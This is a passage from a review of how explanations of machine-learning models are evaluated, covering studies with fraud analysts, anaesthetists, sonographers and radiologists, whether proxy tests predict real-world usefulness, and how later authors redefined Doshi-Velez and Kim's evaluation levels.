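A few researchers have tested explanations on people who do the job in question, such as fraud analysts, anaesthetists and radiologists. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition leaves much of the design of such a study open. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, make it stricter with four requirements:

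- a real task, with the choices that people have at work;
- real data from that work;
- real users, who do the task professionally;
- a design that isolates the incremental effect of the explanation, which is the change in performance due to the explanation alone, over and above the model's prediction.

The last requirement calls for at least three conditions. If people score A with the data alone, B with the data and the prediction, and C with the data, the prediction and the explanation, the explanation's incremental effect is C − B. C − A also includes the effect of the prediction.

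### Five anaesthetists and a missing comparison

In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) tested Prescience, a system that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall to a dangerous level during an operation and lists what raises or lowers that risk. In one example, the odds were 2.4 times higher than normal, mainly because the patient was heavy and taking shallow breaths.

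The researchers trained the model on records from two hospitals, then replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists. The doctors estimated the risk before surgery in 198 cases, and at 523 moments during surgery they estimated the risk that oxygen would fall within five minutes. Each doctor had the system's help with about half of the cases. The table gives the average scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

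| Estimate | Doctors alone | Doctors with risk and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements were large and statistically significant, but no group saw the model's risk estimate without the explanation. A doctor who ignored every explanation and copied the estimate would have scored 0.83 before surgery, above the 0.76 that doctors achieved with both. So the explanations might have helped, or they might have given doctors reasons to depart from an estimate better than their own. Lundberg and colleagues noticed that when doctors departed from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

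The study met the other requirements only in part. The doctors and the records were real, but the doctors estimated risks and didn't treat anyone. The researchers chose the cases so that oxygen fell in about half of the operations and after about a third of the moments. They calculated that if doctors currently anticipate 15% of these events, the system could raise this to 30%, or about 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. They called for trials during live operations to check the improvement. Such a trial could show that the explanations were useful only if it included a group that saw the risk without them.

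### Three fraud analysts and three explanation methods

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included the comparison that the anaesthesia study lacked. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and they used a model that was already scoring payments for an online retailer. Human analysts decided whether to approve or decline the payments whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range.

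Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the system, reviewed 1,300 past transactions. In the first stage they saw only the transaction data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last purchase. They saw the model's score as well in the second stage, and an explanation of the score in the third. The explanations came from three methods:

- LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the transaction.
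- SHAP divides the score among the features by averaging how much each one changes it over all the orders in which they could be added.
- TreeInterpreter, which works on models made of decision trees, follows the transaction down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in risk at the branches that test it.

Each explanation gave the analysts a list of the six most important features, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. Every method used the same format, so any difference in results had to come from the content. The researchers already knew which transactions were fraudulent and chose the sample so that about half were.

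| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

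The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. When they also saw the score, their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to barely better than chance. The researchers suggest that this may be because the transactions came from the range where the model was uncertain. The score carried little information about such cases, but the analysts spent a quarter less time on each decision when they had it, so they may have examined the data less carefully.

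Explanations recovered between half and four fifths of the accuracy lost with the score, depending on the method, but this gain was not statistically significant. With the three methods pooled, accuracy was about 7 points higher than with the score alone, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 15. The drop caused by the score had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the study's threshold was 0.10.

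Whether explanations look useful here depends on what they are compared with. A company that is determined to show analysts the score has some reason to add an explanation, but one that is willing to show only the data might do better to leave out both, unless it cares more about speed than accuracy. With only the first and third stages, researchers would have blamed the explanations for a loss of accuracy that came from the score.

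The analysts also rated the explanations after each transaction. They were less inclined to agree that LIME helped them decide faster, and their decisions were slowest with LIME. Its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of them. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. For a typical transaction, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their features, so an analyst's account of why a payment looked suspicious would have depended heavily on which method the company used.

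Every analyst did the stages in the same order, so practice with the score may account for some of the improvement in the third stage. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, but a smaller effect could still be valuable to a retailer that handles millions of payments. With only three analysts, one person's habits can shift every figure in the table.

### The same test under working conditions

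Amarasinghe and colleagues, including Jesus and several others from the first study, repeated the experiment with professional analysts and real transactions. They kept the same three explanation methods but changed several design features that did not match the analysts' work.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
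| Comparisons for the explanations | Data only; data and score | The same, plus random explanations and irrelevant explanations |
| Main measure of decisions | Accuracy | Money lost through wrong decisions |

The fraud rate determines how much each kind of mistake affects accuracy. Suppose only 15% of the transactions in the first study had been fraudulent, but the analysts had still caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate orders. Their accuracy would have been 77.0% with the data alone, 72.1% with the score, and 80.5% with the score and LIME. It would also have been higher with SHAP (79.5%) and TreeInterpreter (78.1%) than with the data alone. The ranking changes because the analysts declined fewer legitimate orders when they had explanations, and legitimate orders are much more common at the lower fraud rate.

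This calculation is only an illustration, since analysts who see less fraud may behave differently. But it means the first study's main finding, that analysts do best with the data alone, could depend on a fraud rate the researchers chose for convenience. At the lower rate, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, which is better than analysts would do under any of the conditions and a good reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of performance in this job.

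The option to escalate lets an analyst pass a difficult case to someone more senior. Without it, an analyst with serious doubts about an order must guess, and even a weak explanation might change the decision. In ordinary work, where the analyst would ask for help instead, the same explanation might have no effect.

The random and irrelevant explanations work like placebos in a drug trial. If analysts decide better with SHAP than with the score alone, SHAP may be giving them useful information, or any list of features may make them pause and look at the transaction again. If they do just as well with random features, the second reason is more likely, and the company could get the benefit without an explanation method.

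Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions. They describe this conclusion as drastically different from the first study's, and warn that seemingly trivial design choices can mislead researchers about whether a method is useful.

The contrast is probably weaker than they suggest. They describe the first study as finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. An uncertain gain in one small study is compatible with no detectable gain in another. The second study also changed the fraud rate, the options and the measure together, so it can't establish which change mattered most. It still gives the better estimate of what these explanations would do for these analysts, because its conditions were closer to their work.

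### Counting the cost of a wrong decision

The money-based measure is called Percent Dollar Regret, or PDR. It compares the value that a company gets from the analysts' decisions with the value it would have got from perfect ones:

PDR = 1 − (value realised / value possible)

A perfect set of decisions has a PDR of zero, and higher figures are worse. Four weights determine the values:

- λ is the value of a customer's future business, as a multiple of the present order.
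- β and δ determine how much of the present sale and of the future business the company keeps after declining a legitimate order. The customer may try again, or may never come back.
- α is the loss from approving a fraudulent order, as a multiple of its price.

An approved legitimate order of price v is therefore worth v × (1 + λ), and an approved fraudulent one is worth −α × v. A declined fraudulent order is worth 0.

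Suppose an analyst reviews four legitimate orders of $100 and one fraudulent order of $400, with illustrative weights of λ = 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and α = 2. Each legitimate order is worth $100 now and $100 in future business, so perfect decisions would yield 4 × $200 = $800.

Two analysts who each make one mistake in five decisions can have very different PDRs. An analyst who declines the fraudulent order and one legitimate order gets the full $200 from each of the other three legitimate orders. With β and δ at 0.5, the company also keeps half of the sale and half of the future business from the declined customer, which is $100. The total is $700, so PDR is 1 − 700/800 = 12.5%. An analyst who approves everything gets the full $800 from the legitimate orders but loses 2 × $400 = $800 on the fraudulent one, so PDR is 100%.

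| Decisions | Accuracy | Value realised | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the fraudulent order and one legitimate order | 80% | $700 | 12.5% |
| Approve everything | 80% | $0 | 100% |
| Decline everything | 20% | $400 | 50% |

The last row has by far the lowest accuracy, yet it costs the company half as much as approving everything. An explanation that helped analysts catch a few expensive frauds could be very valuable even if it lowered their accuracy, but it would look like a failure in a study that measured only accuracy.

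A weakness of the measure is that its results depend on the chosen weights. In the example, approving everything becomes the cheaper of the last two policies if α falls below 1. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave α a size of 3 (they print it as −3, but the formula already treats it as a loss). With that value and the other weights unchanged, approving everything would have a PDR of 150%, because the company would lose more than the legitimate orders were worth. Anyone applying the study's result to another retailer has to ask whether the weights would be similar there.

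PDR is also noisier than accuracy. In the example, a single decision about the $400 order moves it by 100 percentage points. In a real sample, a few expensive orders can similarly dominate the result, which makes a modest benefit from explanations hard to detect. A study that finds no benefit with very few analysts is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Both studies also concern one company and one way of presenting explanations. A list of six features may add little to what an experienced analyst can already see in the transaction data. LIME and SHAP date from 2016 and 2017, and neither study tested newer systems that give explanations in sentences or answer an analyst's questions. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods for particular applications instead of relying on general-purpose ones. That seems reasonable, but their experiment didn't test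 it.

### Recent trials with clinicians

Medical researchers have since used the same three-stage design. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians first saw only the images, then the model's estimates as well, and finally also an explanation that matched parts of each image to similar parts of training images. At least a day passed between stages.

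The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers tested it as if different people had taken part in each stage, but the published changes for each clinician allow a more sensitive comparison. That comparison gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days.

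The effect varied widely around this average. With explanations, two clinicians' errors fell by 7.1 days each, while two others' errors rose by more than 4 days. One of the two who did worse wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who they would be. A hospital therefore could not easily give the explanations only to the people who would benefit.

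The participants were professional sonographers, but the task differed from their usual work. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is trained to judge age by eye. This unfamiliarity may have made the participants more willing to accept the model's estimates. None of them had used the explanation format before, either.

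The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result from a study with a more familiar task. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and a map of the important pixels. The gain from adding the map was again not significant.

Explanations have helped in other trials. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the relevant areas than when it gave only its prediction. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Highlighting may suit this task especially well because a radiologist can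 check the marked area for a lesion.

The largest of these trials tested explanations written by a language model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group worked unaided, and each of the others received a different kind of output from GPT-4, an older model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

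Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group, and 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw little beyond the diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the unaided group.

Part of the 7.2 points may come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. This comparison used fewer cases, so it could have missed a real benefit. An experiment could separate the effect of the explanations from that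 of better advice by giving every group the same diagnoses and varying only the text around them.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's mistakes. Their figures support this in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but not with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists accepted wrong advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis, depending on whether the brief text accompanying it was correct. With the list, they accepted a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time. The reasoning seems mainly to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

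GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in this study, and the models for fetal age and anaesthesia also beat the clinicians they assisted. When a model is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation that persuades them to copy it more often will tend to raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them recognise its errors.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to routine work. Eight professional sleep scorers each marked brief disturbances in about twelve hours of clinical recordings, which is a normal part of their job. They worked without assistance, with a model that only suggested where the disturbances were, or with a transparent version of that model. They used the model either from the start or to check their own finished work.

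When scorers used the model as a check, the transparent version improved their accuracy on individual disturbances by a median of about 30% over the plain version. Checking also took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Besides showing which signals had influenced the model, the transparent version displayed the model's confidence at every moment, its threshold for reporting a disturbance and the most likely starting point. A scorer could have improved just by rechecking low-confidence suggestions. In the main comparison, the researchers also judged the scorers against the clinical standard they had used to train the model, so scorers who moved towards the model's answers would tend to get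 better marks. Kraft and colleagues therefore also compared the results with a consensus of the human scorers, since experts at different sleep clinics often disagree about what counts as a disturbance.

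## Whether success at one level predicts success at the next

Most researchers can't pay radiologists or fraud analysts to try out every new explanation method, so they run a cheaper test and assume that if method A beats method B on it, A will also beat B in practice. The size of the benefit doesn't have to carry over, because a researcher choosing between two explanations for a pneumonia ward only needs to know which one would help doctors more.

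To test whether success at one level predicts success at the next, researchers have to measure the same explanations at both levels. They have compared computed scores with people's performance, results on simplified tasks with results on decision tasks, and people's ratings with their performance, but rarely with professionals doing their own jobs.

### From computed scores to people

Most of the evidence on computed scores comes from studies of saliency maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map from GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation, two leading methods. The researchers scored the maps in three common ways, all of which check whether the highlighted area matches a box a person drew around the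 object.

For GradCAM on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of animals and objects, the three scores correlated with the accuracy of people's answers at 0.15 to 0.22, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on photographs of dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections.

These figures probably understate the relationship, because only about two people judged each map. If people's true accuracy averaged 80% across pictures with a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise from using two judges would shrink any correlation by more than a third, but correcting for this would raise 0.22 only to about 0.35. A more serious limitation is that the scores measure agreement with a human outline, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

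The study also included maps from a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier, so these maps can't explain the classifier. Yet people who saw them judged 72.1% of the ImageNet labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM and 72.4% for people who saw no map. People who saw three similar training pictures did better, at 76.1%. On dog breeds, the similar pictures lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, but the classifier was wrong about two thirds of the pictures in this test. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the deliberately altered pictures and weighted the rest to match the original collection, similar pictures gave the highest accuracy for dogs too, at 82.9%. The ranking depended on the mix of cases, as in the fraud studies.

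Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a measure of faithfulness. Their participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps, and did this three times. The researchers divided accuracy by that of people who had trained without maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped. About 240 people worked on each of three problems:

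- a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background;
- a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape;
- a classifier that often confused two kinds of fox.

GradCAM was the most useful of six methods for the huskies and wolves (1.34), but no method helped with the foxes. A method called Saliency tied for last place on the huskies and wolves (1.06) and for first place on the leaves (1.13). The ranking of methods on one simplified task may therefore fail to predict the ranking even on another simplified task.

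When Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting important pixels, more faithful methods were not more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. They suggest that a map of important pixels shows people where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the ears' shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, the maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. But the researchers looked for this pattern after the maps had failed on the foxes, and the evidence for it comes largely from differences between three problems.

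Another weakness of comparing existing methods is that their maps differ in detail and complexity as well as in faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by constructing the explanations themselves. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A highlighted band showed where to look. The researchers moved the band so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct area, without changing anything else about it.

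After 20 practice trials with feedback, people predicted the system's answers for 20 new lines. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness mattered here, but only some differences in it had a clear effect. Accuracy fell when correctness dropped from 85% to 70%, but the further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users. The conditions were also unusually favorable for transfer, because participants had no other clues and the researchers knew exactly how correct each explanation was, which a real faithfulness metric only estimates.

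Baer and colleagues also describe a study by Kares and others in which computed scores, ratings and simplified tasks gave conflicting results about which of three saliency methods was best. Results are similar for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated metrics with people's ratings of quality and found mostly weak correlations that varied between datasets. Combining several metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. This is only indirect evidence about usefulness, since ratings may also be a poor guide to performance.

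A proxy metric can predict human performance when it closely reflects the task. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations a person would need to run a model by hand. Among 1,000 participants, accuracy fell as the count rose, both in working out the model's prediction and in working out how a change to the input would affect it. This validates the count only for these exercises, where more steps give people more chances to make a mistake.

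### From guessing the AI's answer to making a decision

Buçinca and colleagues used the same 24 photographs of meals in a simplified task and in what they called an actual decision-making task. In both, a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers made it wrong about 6 of the 24 meals.

Participants saw one kind of explanation in each half of the session. Example-based explanations showed four other meals that the system identified as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the system had recognised, and participants had to apply what they knew about the fat in each.

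In the simplified task, 183 online workers guessed what the system would answer. In the decision task, 102 online workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the system's recommendation, and 65 saw it with explanations. The table compares these 65 with the 183 workers in the simplified task.

| Measure | Guessing, with examples | Guessing, with rules | Deciding, with examples | Deciding, with rules |
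|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers, all meals | 64% | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct answers when the system was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

(The overall figures for decisions are weighted averages of the results for right and wrong recommendations.)

People who guessed the system's answers trusted and preferred the examples. People who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the rules, even though they caught more of the system's errors with the examples. The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

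This shows that a simplified task can mislead researchers about which explanation people will prefer in a more realistic one. The evidence that it misleads them about performance is weaker. Guessing accuracy was the same for both explanations, so it didn't reveal a 15-point difference in catching errors, but it didn't suggest that the worse explanation was better. People in the simplified task preferred the examples, which were better for catching errors, so a researcher who relied on their preferences would have made a better choice than one who relied on preferences in the more realistic task.

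Overall accuracy with explanations was also about the same as people would have achieved by accepting every recommendation, which would have made them right on 75% of the meals. Explanations helped compared with the recommendation alone, where accuracy was 68%. Without any assistance it was 46%.

### The cognitive-effort account

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to the effort each kind of explanation requires. People in the simplified task rated the rules as more mentally demanding than the examples (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5). They had to read both, so they preferred the easier kind. People making their own decisions may have skipped the rules and accepted the recommendation, which would account for the errors they missed. The researchers add that a system whose explanations take more thought may also seem more competent.

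Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, similar to the result of the simplified task. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use a system, can change how they use it.

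The account is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The researchers didn't measure how long people spent reading each kind of explanation, and graduate students in a laboratory may differ from online workers in other ways. A better test would randomly assign people to make decisions with or without thinking aloud, and record how long they looked at the explanations.

The decision task was also less realistic than its name suggests. Buçinca and colleagues count it as application-grounded because lay people are the intended users of such a system, but the participants were paid workers judging photographs with a simulated system rather than people choosing what to eat. The study shows that results can change between two online exercises, one closer to real use than the other.

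### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had an advantage over that design because the same people did both tasks. In its first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 online workers, most participants guessed what price a model would predict for a New York apartment, saw the model's prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Its predictions were the same in every version for all but one of the test apartments.

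People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, which made this version the most interpretable by the standard of forward simulation. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the predictions.

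The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was much too high because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than those who could not, so the formula that helped people predict the model also made them worse at correcting it.

One possible reason was that people who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price, and this number influenced their own estimate. Another was that the formula distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. Two further experiments help to separate these explanations:

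- In the third experiment, with about 1,000 people, participants estimated every price before they had seen the model. The formula then had no detectable effect on how well they corrected its mistakes.
- In the fourth, with 800 people, nobody had to guess the model's prediction. The formula still made people worse at correcting the model, so writing down its price can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, the harm essentially disappeared.

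Distraction seems the more likely reason, which suggests that the harm depends on how the system presents the formula. A designer could warn users about unusual cases or hide the formula until someone asks for it, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test hiding it.

Their results also contain some evidence for transfer. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst both at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, but it suggests that a very poor score on a simplified task can warn of poor performance at the next level.

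### From ratings to performance

Ratings are the easiest data to collect from people, but people can rate an explanation highly because it leaves out what they need to know. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The model used race and gender, which the law students in the study had said it should not use, and ignored the two features they most wanted it to use, previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

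The researchers then divided 41 law students into four groups. One group saw the model itself, and each of the others saw a different explanation of it. The researchers asked all the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% | 100% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% | 98.9% |
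| Explanation with none of these four features | 70% | 97.3% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 88% | 98.2% |

An explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions without mentioning race because other features can be correlated with it. In the extreme case, two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal. If the model predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, an explanation that uses x₁ will have perfect fidelity even though x₁ is the wrong feature.

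Each group had only about ten students, but a difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. Neither high fidelity nor high trust, then, guarantees that people have learned what matters to them about a model. But Lakkaraju and Bastani measured stated trust, and the students made no bail decisions, so we don't know from this study how much worse their decisions would have been.

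Professionals can also be confident in explanations that they have not understood. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model, its data and one of two popular interpretability tools, and asked questions meant to reveal six common problems. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of some high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, and this produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants noticed anything suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

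On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the tools' charts at 5.6 out of 7. Every participant had a tool, so the study doesn't show that the tools caused the oversights. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later compared machine learning practitioners with and without interpretability tools in an experiment with 119 participants. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. This explanation is close to the cognitive-effort account.

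Ratings do sometimes agree with performance. In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur, Nori and colleagues compared SHAP with a tool that displays a model as one graph per feature. People who used the graphs answered more questions correctly and were also more confident that they understood what they saw, so the confidence ratings alone would have identified the better tool.

How well ratings predict test performance also depends on what people are asked to rate. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who were more satisfied with their practice tended to make smaller errors in the later test (correlation −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had more explanatory power (−0.32). Satisfaction with the AI agent had almost no relationship with error (−0.07). But these correlations compare people rather than explanations, so they may arise because people who find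 the task easy both enjoy the practice and do well in the test.

Baer and colleagues found that ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If this holds more widely, it is a serious problem for questionnaires, because researchers would need to know an explanation was correct before relying on what people said about it.

### How strong the case against transfer is

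The apartment experiments show that success on a simpler test does not always carry over. The same formula that helped people predict the model's output made it harder for them to correct the model, and this harm appeared in three of the four experiments.

There are far too few comparisons to estimate how often rankings reverse. Suppose a simplified task picked the better of two methods 80% of the time, which would make it very useful. One comparison in five would still show a reversal, and researchers might be more likely to publish that one than the four that agreed. Strong evidence for transfer would also require many comparisons. Ten agreements in a row would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 74%.

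None of these studies compared a simplified task with professionals' decisions in their own work. The fraud studies included professionals but had no matching simplified task. Reviews such as *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) examine whether explanations improve decisions, but even a precise estimate of the average benefit would not show whether the methods that did best on simpler tests were the ones that helped most. To find that out, researchers would need to test several methods on the same problem at both levels.

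For now, a small lead on a simplified test is poor evidence that one method will be more useful than another, but there is much less reason to object to using such tests to reject bad explanations. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, nobody predicted more than 75% of the system's answers when the highlighted band covered 70% of the right area or less. The formula that people found hardest to use for predicting apartment prices was also the one with the worst estimates. A developer with 20 candidate methods could reasonably discard those that leave people close to guessing, provided that the simplified task gives people the information they would have at work.

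## Cases that fit no level, and how later authors redrew the scheme

Replacing online volunteers who apply a rule list with doctors who decide whom to admit changes both the participants and the task. If the results differ, either change could be responsible. The three levels combine these two variables, and separating them gives a grid with participants on one axis and tasks on the other.

| Who takes part | Computed score | Exercise | Real work |
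|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Counting the rules in a list (functionally grounded) | Not possible | A program uses a model's internal features to detect harmful requests (no clear level) |
| A simulated user | Not possible | A language model predicts a classifier's answers (no clear level) | A trained program judges payments with the help of explanations (no clear level) |
| Lay people | Not possible | Volunteers apply rules about imaginary aliens (human-grounded) | Students do homework with a hint system (application-grounded) |
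| Experts | Not possible | Radiologists predict what an AI system will answer (no clear level) | Fraud analysts review payments (application-grounded) |

Four of the twelve cells are impossible by definition, because a computed score has no participants and an exercise requires them. The 2017 scheme clearly covers four of the other eight.

### Intended users, experts and stand-ins

Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of application-grounded experiments mentions only domain experts, and later authors often treat expertise as part of the definition. For example, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes this level as experts performing real-world tasks. But Doshi-Velez and Kim also gave a homework-hint system as an example, which researchers would judge by whether students do better on a later test.

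Buçinca and colleagues instead call for testing with a system's intended users, who need not be experts. This rule seems better, because the users of an app that tells rejected borrowers how to get a loan are not experts. Evaluators still need to check that the task matches real use, since judging photographs of meals for pay is not the same as choosing a meal.

Studies in which experts work on historical data raise a different problem, because the experts' decisions have no consequences. A fraud analyst who reviews old payments, for example, can't lose the company any money. Doshi-Velez and Kim's allowance for simpler or partial tasks covers such studies, and the four requirements that Amarasinghe and colleagues added don't include real consequences. "Application-grounded" is therefore a fair label, but researchers should state that nothing was at stake. Analysts might skim an explanation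 when mistakes don't matter, or study it more patiently than they would on a busy day.

A task can be artificial even when experts perform it. The sonographers in the fetal-age study, for example, were not doing their usual job. A radiologist who predicts an AI system's answers is even further from ordinary work, because diagnosing patients doesn't involve predicting those answers. Buçinca and colleagues place such exercises close to human-grounded evaluation, whoever does them.

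The hardest case to classify is an evaluation in which a language model stands in for a human participant. Under a literal reading of the 2017 definitions, this evaluation is functionally grounded because no people take part. However, the model is doing a human task, and the researcher has no formal definition of interpretability to compute. It makes most sense to treat the result as a proxy metric, which needs validation against people like any other.

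### "Functionally grounded" as a name for faithfulness

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing models, uses the 2017 terms differently. It defines functionally grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model (faithfulness), and human-grounded evaluation as checking whether the explanation is useful to people.

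This changes what the terms cover. Counting the rules in a list is a standard functionally grounded evaluation in the original sense, but it measures neither faithfulness nor usefulness to people. Madsen and colleagues apply the terms to explanations as well as tests. They describe an explanation in ordinary sentences as typically more human-grounded than a set of highlighted words, but possibly less functionally grounded. They expect a trade-off between the two qualities because people need an explanation to select a few causes.

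Madsen and colleagues also change how the levels relate to each other. Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels differ in cost and in how directly they test usefulness, so a good trial with doctors could make a cheaper test unnecessary. In the later version, researchers need both kinds of evidence, because an explanation can help people without being faithful. The argument is sound, but the words "faithful" and "useful" would express it more clearly. Readers who see "functionally grounded" in a paper have to check whether it means a test without people or a test of faithfulness.

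### Simulated users trained for one job

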